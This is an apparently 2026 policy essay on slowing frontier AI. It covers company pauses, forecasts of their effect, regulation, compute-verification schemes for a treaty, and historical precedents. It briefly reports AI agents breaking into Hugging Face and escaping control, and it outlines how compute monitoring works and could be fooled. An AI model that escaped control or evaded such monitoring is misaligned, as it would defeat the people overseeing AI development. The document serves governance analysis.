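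He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, at first 60 to 90 days.

A company in the original dilemma would never delay on its own. Anthropic did, so either its payoffs are different from those in the table or the delay cost it very little. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Eli Lifland, who works there, used the group's forecasting model to estimate how far Anthropic's steps would move that date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

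| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60–90 days with every new model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

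A six-week wait before a pretraining run causes a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, giving the company better methods to use when the run starts. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. He also calls the figures for the 60–90 day wait highly uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But the estimate for the pretraining delay would have to be too low by a factor of ten to reach even a month.

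The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's partial pause in August, which probably added much less to the time margin than its length suggests. The pause may still have been worthwhile, because a company can reduce risk by using a delay for repairs, even if the date doesn't move at all. Anthropic's six weeks could also reduce risk if they prevent someone from stealing the model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was more critical of the 14-day waits. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six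 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks, and Anthropic could use its previous model for research during each of them.

Lifland views the wait more favorably, calling it "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones. He would still prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, because he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development rather than a year or two.

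### Releases, lobbying and departures

The companies kept competing throughout. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before it published Pachocki's essay, its most serious warning. Two days after the essay, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

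Spending also makes it harder to stop. Russell says the companies plan to spend a trillion dollars of other people's money on building artificial general intelligence. A company that has promised investors a return on that money has more to lose if it pauses and its rivals don't. Suppose this lowers the payoff for pausing alone from 1 to 0 in the version of the game that depends on trust. The company then has to be 80% sure that its rival will pause, up from 67%.

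OpenAI's handling of its safety staff is more disputed. On 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes (also covered in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

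Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts whether merging safety with research gives safety staff more influence over training or puts them under managers who answer for how capable the next model is. It matters who does the assessments because Pachocki wants documents like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become mandatory standards for the whole industry. OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases, but the company set them itself and can relax them.

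Of OpenAI's conduct, its lobbying fits worst with what its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and prominent critic of the industry, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Pachocki wants enforcement by outside auditors, and audits required by law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so a company that wanted to escape the dilemma should welcome them. Bores is not neutral, however, and OpenAI may have had good objections to particular bills.

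OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that the law doesn't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that OpenAI didn't have such a policy yet and said it wasn't the only company without one.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

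Coxon gave up a job over this, which is good evidence that he means what he says. His departure probably did little to slow Anthropic, which can hire another researcher. Staff could have more influence through recruitment, which Amodei considers very important. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and in the game it would act as a reward for pausing.

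In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that a company has to stay near the front to pull others along, so Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence while trying to improve how people run it. Amodei concedes that this tension is real but argues that the strategy's record justifies it, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

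The autumn's events fit a modest version of Amodei's theory. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, OpenAI has promised to match it, and both have published previously secret figures. These steps make the companies easier to check and barely slow them down. The September statements therefore seem to have affected the companies' openness much more than their speed. OpenAI's longest pause began in August, before those statements, in response to the attack on Hugging Face, which has so far slowed training more visibly than any essay has.

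### Whether the warnings are good for business

Some people think the warnings are mainly a way of making money. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

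The stock market's reaction gives this view some support. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after dipping below their initial price the week before, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Russell thinks investors would fire a CEO who refused to release anything until the control problem was solved, but a six-week delay is a much smaller request. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, and perhaps a longer one than any company has tried.

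A wish to protect its lead would explain Anthropic's call for pacing. It explains less well why companies that were behind agreed within hours, though they too would gain if Anthropic slowed down. It doesn't explain Coxon at all. Even when a company profits from a warning, the warning can be true, and people should still check the evidence for it.

Karpf's main conclusion, that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, because in the game a sincere CEO who expects the others to race will race too. A penalty large enough to change that would have to come from outside the companies. Amodei is asking for one, through a law that would also bind Anthropic. If a bill with a 60-day wait ever comes close to passing, people could compare the essays with what each company's lobbyists ask for.

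## What governments have done and could still do

Amodei asked for binding law three months before he asked companies to slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything.

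Amodei admits that some of the delay was deliberate. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the real risks. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only made companies disclose more. By June, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify going beyond disclosure, and he worried that even governments' early actions were at least a year behind.

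He wants AI to be regulated the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly. The law would need safeguards against officials using this power to reward friends.

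This would be a large change, but it focuses on a model's release, and some of the danger comes before then. A regulator whose job began at release could not have blocked the research prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### What Washington can stop

The US government showed in June that it can act within days. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the Commerce Department had effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks. To comply with a directive against foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic took both models offline days after unveiling them. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people told CNBC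 in July that officials were now choosing who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied giving approvals.

The written rules are much weaker than this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered. The order states that the section creating the scheme doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department was nevertheless keeping a model off the market, presumably under other powers. Officials finalised the voluntary scheme in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White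 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The executive branch moved very fast on hacking, but it did so without public criteria and could drop the practice just as fast. Its response to agents escaping control was slower and softer. On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, it issued another order and reached an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

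Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By mid-October it was telling companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it got the companies to commit to deadlines. The main ones are that each company will hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish, and the companies' commitments are not legally binding.

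Congress fits Amodei's description better. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Other senators had a "kill switch" bill and a safety bill, or wanted to ban superintelligence, but none of these proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed the lack of consensus partly on Trump's opposition to regulation. The negotiations had stalled by the day the White House unveiled its accord, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

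The bills have become much stronger since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December, all of which would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside the companies, require the companies to test models before even internal use, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft from two House members would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

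Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. Even if the new Congress passed it and the president signed it in January 2027, which is very optimistic, those measures would not apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, which would make the delay less damaging if the Secretary were willing to use them.

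Voters are not the main obstacle to AI regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. They probably disagree a lot about what a guardrail is, and few are likely to have been thinking about an 18-month implementation period.

### State, European and Chinese rules

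California, New York and Illinois have the main American state laws on frontier models. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. It doesn't give any official the power to block a model's release.

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the European market. The Commission could therefore have few grounds to act against a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only in its own offices.

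China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the assessment works much like a licence. But officials wrote the rules largely with political content in mind, and exempted systems that developers don't offer to the public.

| Where | What binds companies | Could officials stop a dangerous model? |
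|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Case-by-case directives, no general safety law | They have delayed releases |
| US, states | Disclosure and incident reporting | No |
| European Union | The AI Act | Yes, on the European market |
| China | Assessment before public release | Yes, for public services |

All three powers can therefore delay a release. But none of these rules clearly lets anyone stop a training run or stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen.

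### "We can't pause"

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason for not going further. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His view matters because Trump's June order made the Treasury Secretary one of the officials in charge of the testing scheme.

Every government can make the same argument about its rivals. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* notes that "they" means China to Americans, America to the Chinese, and both to Europeans and Indians. Countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies.

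Chinese officials' statements suggest that China hasn't ruled out limits on AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver can't confidently step on the accelerator without working brakes. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called for international cooperation on AI safety, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) named loss of human control as a risk to prevent. In late 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models. China had also agreed with the United States that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

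These are mostly statements, and conduct in China is less encouraging. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company's goal was superintelligence, and it was spending heavily to get there. China has not offered in any of these documents to stop training larger models. A sceptic could say that a country that is behind has every reason to praise cooperation while it catches up, and I don't see how the statements alone could refute that.

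Bessent may well be right that China won't pause alone, but hardly anyone proposes that it should. Until somebody makes a serious offer, nobody can know whether China would pause if the United States did too and each country could check that the other had stopped. Bessent also leaves out what the United States would gain by building a superintelligence first. If no one can control such a system, the United States would lose control of it too.

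The United States has some room to slow down even if China does not. Amodei thinks American restrictions on chip exports have contributed greatly to the country's lead. A country that is six months ahead can spend several of those months on safety and still be ahead, but it can do this only once. Amodei's larger plan is for a coalition of democracies to share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders. This might gain more time, but Beijing could easily read it as a plan to win the race.

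### Declarations and a lawsuit

Smaller groups of countries have tried declarations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be useful, since it took a long time for anyone to connect OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face, but the call does not require any signatory to slow down.

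Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be remarkably fast for a treaty, but METR's time horizon doubles three times in a year.

Courts could act without a new law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings. A judge can order a halt within weeks, but that would be a surprising use of consumer law.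 An order against five American companies also would not bind anyone else, so Bessent's objection would still apply.

### How an agreement to stop would work

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on superintelligence that would apply to everyone, everywhere, and the campaign group counts more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters. Inspectors can't observe a superintelligence until somebody has built it, so a ban has to limit something earlier that they can count.

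The usual quantity to regulate is training computation, measured in arithmetical operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twenty times the limit, so the ban would stop frontier training altogether. People could keep using existing models that are safe. The treaty would also ban research that makes dangerous systems easier to train, which is much harder to police than a warehouse-sized computer.

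The next step is to count the chips. Counting new ones is easier than it sounds, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. The draft would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, and a hobbyist with only a few would need much longer.

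Chips that companies have already sold would be the hardest to include in an international register. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip sent to Megaspeed, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the manufacturer's own count is in dispute, the register will start with gaps.

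Inspectors must then find out what the registered chips are doing, ideally without learning trade secrets. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough to show how those weights came about.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and check them against the records, repeating small pieces of the training where necessary.

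Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a company secretly uses 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. The security of the chips matters as much as the size of the sample, because a company that could fool the fingerprinting could pass the check even if its chips were sampled.

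Inspectors can't randomly check data centres they don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ways to find hidden ones, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records and whistleblowers. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. One with 1,000 draws about 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary buildings do, and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. Satellites therefore help less as the limit gets stricter, and the agreement depends more on chip tracking and whistleblowers.

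A country that broke the treaty would first face trade penalties, above all being cut off from chips. The MIRI draft would also allow others to sabotage or destroy its hardware if it seemed about to build superintelligence. That is alarming between nuclear powers, but Keep The Future Human argues that an unrestrained race carries the same danger, because a government that sees a rival approaching decisive power will want to attack whether or not a treaty allows it. With a treaty, both sides would at least know in advance which acts would provoke an attack.

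Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually rely on six largely independent kinds of check, but many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested. A cruder agreement could start sooner, because it is far easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing. Two governments that were frightened enough could shut the largest sites first and work out more detailed inspections later. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

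### What delay does to a limit

Waiting makes such an agreement harder because AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

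This figure doesn't apply directly to a limit on training. Epoch measured what people pay to run models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their prices, whereas a treaty would count the operations used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Its data end in 2023, so the current rate could be higher, particularly if AI is speeding up research.

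The table shows how long a fixed limit would last at different rates of progress. The 13-fold column is a pessimistic bound, and the last column is for a scenario in which a ban on research has slowed progress considerably.

| Computing needed for a dangerous model when the limit begins | Falls 13-fold a year | Falls 2.8-fold a year | Halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 11 months | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
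| 100 times the limit | 1.8 years | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 2.7 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. If research continued at the middle rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years. Sixteen H100s, too few to need registering, could train it in about 80 days, though it might take longer in practice because some improvements work well only in large runs. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each time they would have to inspect more machines, including smaller ones.

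Laws already in force have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>. At the middle rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations now would fall below both thresholds within three years.

Epoch's figure is more relevant to models that already exist. Once somebody has stolen a model or published its weights, a limit on training can't stop people from running it. If the cost of running AI agents of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, a group that can afford 100 such agents this year can afford 1,300 next year. If governments reach an agreement before a dangerous model exists, they have to monitor a few thousand large buildings at most, whereas afterwards they might have to find every copy of the model.

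### Waiting for a disaster

Russell says the head of one AI company told him that governments won't intervene effectively until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident. According to Gardels, the company head considers this the best case, because the alternative is that governments do nothing until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe happens.

This is one unnamed executive's opinion, reported secondhand, and events in 2026 partly contradict it. Officials started vetting models without a disaster, because they were worried by Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet an accord, a task force and three serious bills followed within five months. But the accord is voluntary and Congress has passed none of the bills, so the executive could fairly reply that none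 of this is effective intervention yet.

Waiting for a disaster is a terrible plan. The disaster would have to be bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them in charge, and people would have to recognise that AI had caused it. Even if disasters have led to limits on other technologies, an advanced AI, unlike a nuclear reactor, might copy itself to another country while a parliament debates. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

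Governments that won't go that far could still prepare by passing emergency powers, training inspectors, and finding out where the chips are. If the disaster came, they could then act in days, as the Commerce Department did in June, instead of spending the first 18 months setting up an office.

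## Earlier technologies that were restrained, or were not

People have restrained dangerous technologies in the past, sometimes before a disaster happened. Five cases show how long it took to get from a first warning to a binding limit, what people gave up for it, and how they could tell whether others were complying.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg joined genes from a tumour virus to bacterial DNA, making recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. A colleague worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he paused the work. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

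The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes what followed. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking everyone to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976.

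The rules matched precautions to risk. The safest experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, and the most dangerous needed airlocks and showers. For some work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could cut off funding to laboratories that broke the rules.

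According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the Yale scientist Francis Black complained at an earlier meeting that the precautions would slow cancer research, and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". AI companies make much the same argument today. The rules may even have helped business in the long run. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston made the modern biotechnology industry there possible.

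This is the fastest and cleanest success of the five, but the danger turned out to be small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health. The National Library of Medicine says that the NIH rules could be amended and that experience soon showed the dangers to be minimal. *Scientific slop*, a critique of how science is handling generative AI, says that most restrictions were lifted within a decade because of competition. Both explanations could be true, in which case nobody knows whether the rules would have survived the competition if the danger had been serious.

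Berg doubted that the method would work for later disputes, because he thought economic interests and clashing values would make agreement much harder. In 1974 the people warning of the risks were the ones doing the experiments, and they settled the matter before anyone had organised against them. Many of the people warning about AI also build it, but their companies had billions of dollars at stake before they asked anyone to slow down.

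### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they seemed safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative" (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). American consumers more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. European governments, under pressure from their producers, did very little.

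In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont, which by then was making good progress on substitutes for CFCs, endorsed international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) quotes George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, who remembered telling the president, "We should take out an insurance policy". The first version was weak and covered only about a dozen substances. On the first day, 24 countries and the European Community signed it. Governments kept tightening it, and it now covers almost 100 substances and every country in the United Nations.

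Complying with the Montreal Protocol was cheap compared with the benefits. The US government estimated, in figures Sunstein reproduces, that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. For the world as a whole, Sunstein gives a cost of about $235 billion by 2060. The US benefit estimates include deaths avoided until 2165, so they shouldn't be taken too literally. But they explain why Sunstein says ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma, the trap that Russell thinks AI companies are in.

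Breaches of the Montreal Protocol can be detected because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, describes the first serious breach. Emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter by 2014–2016, although the treaty had banned its production since 2010. Researchers reported the rise in 2018 and traced at least 40% to 60% of it to eastern China. China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions were back to their earlier level.

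Tracing the emissions took some luck. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* says that their source would have remained unknown if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, because there are so few measuring stations. The network is now shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

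The damage can be reversed, but only very slowly. Andersen and colleagues cite a 2022 assessment that expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066, 92 years after the first warning. A single year's hole is a poor guide to the trend. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather and says the recovery is still on track. Governments responded late and still succeeded because the delay did not make the damage permanent.

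### Nuclear weapons

Leo Szilard tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before anyone had a nuclear weapon. In early 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached America, he asked other physicists to keep quiet about measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. The plan failed because one team, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused and published in *Nature* that spring. Within days of the team's April paper, two German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of a new explosive.

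A second attempt, begun in 1940, was more successful. American journals held back papers on fission, and German physicists never learned of Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor. Grace (2022) suggests in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that AI researchers could copy this arrangement, with journals confirming that a result exists without revealing it. By 1940, however, secrecy could only slow a rival. Szilard had already helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in building the bomb first.

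Binding limits came much later, after the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities and the superpowers had nearly gone to war over Cuba in October 1962. Less than ten months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Other countries could easily detect such tests, partly from the fallout. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so they gave up little by signing it.

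The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and required its other members to have none, with inspectors checking their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Half a century later, nine had it. The treaty helped keep the number low, as did the difficulty of enriching uranium in secret and American promises to defend allies that had no bomb. But the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, and nobody could undo the harm from a nuclear war.

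### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. Countries had agreed in 1925 not to use germs in war, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced American biological weapons. This was a fairly easy promise for a country with nuclear weapons to make. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 parties to the convention and report no documented case of one country attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since it took effect. They credit the convention with keeping people safe.

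Their editorial leaves out the Soviet Union, which signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the leak in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

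This is the most worrying of the five cases for anyone hoping for an AI treaty. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium plant, but inspectors could miss a small team looking for more efficient ways to train AI, just as they could miss a germ laboratory.

### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, dates from 2012. By 2015 leading scientists were warning against using it on embryos that would become children, because those children could pass the changes on to their descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV.

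Other scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for implanting edited embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made the practice a crime. Many other countries already had laws against it, and a 1997 European convention forbids it in the countries that have ratified it, but there is no global treaty. After a third child was born from He's experiment, years passed without anyone announcing another. Most families lose little by obeying the rules, since couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

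However, detection worked badly, and the world found out largely because He wanted it to. Several American scientists knew about his plans, or even about the pregnancy, but did not go public. The restraint also may not last, since by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

### The five cases compared

| Case | First warning | Trigger | Binding limit | Cost of complying | How breaches show | Can people undo the harm? |
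|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Early 1970s | Gene transfer into *E. coli*, 1973 | NIH rules, 1976 | Short delay, safer laboratories | Published papers, funders' checks | Perhaps not, but none is known |
| Ozone | 1974 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About $235 billion | Air samples | Yes, by about 2066 |
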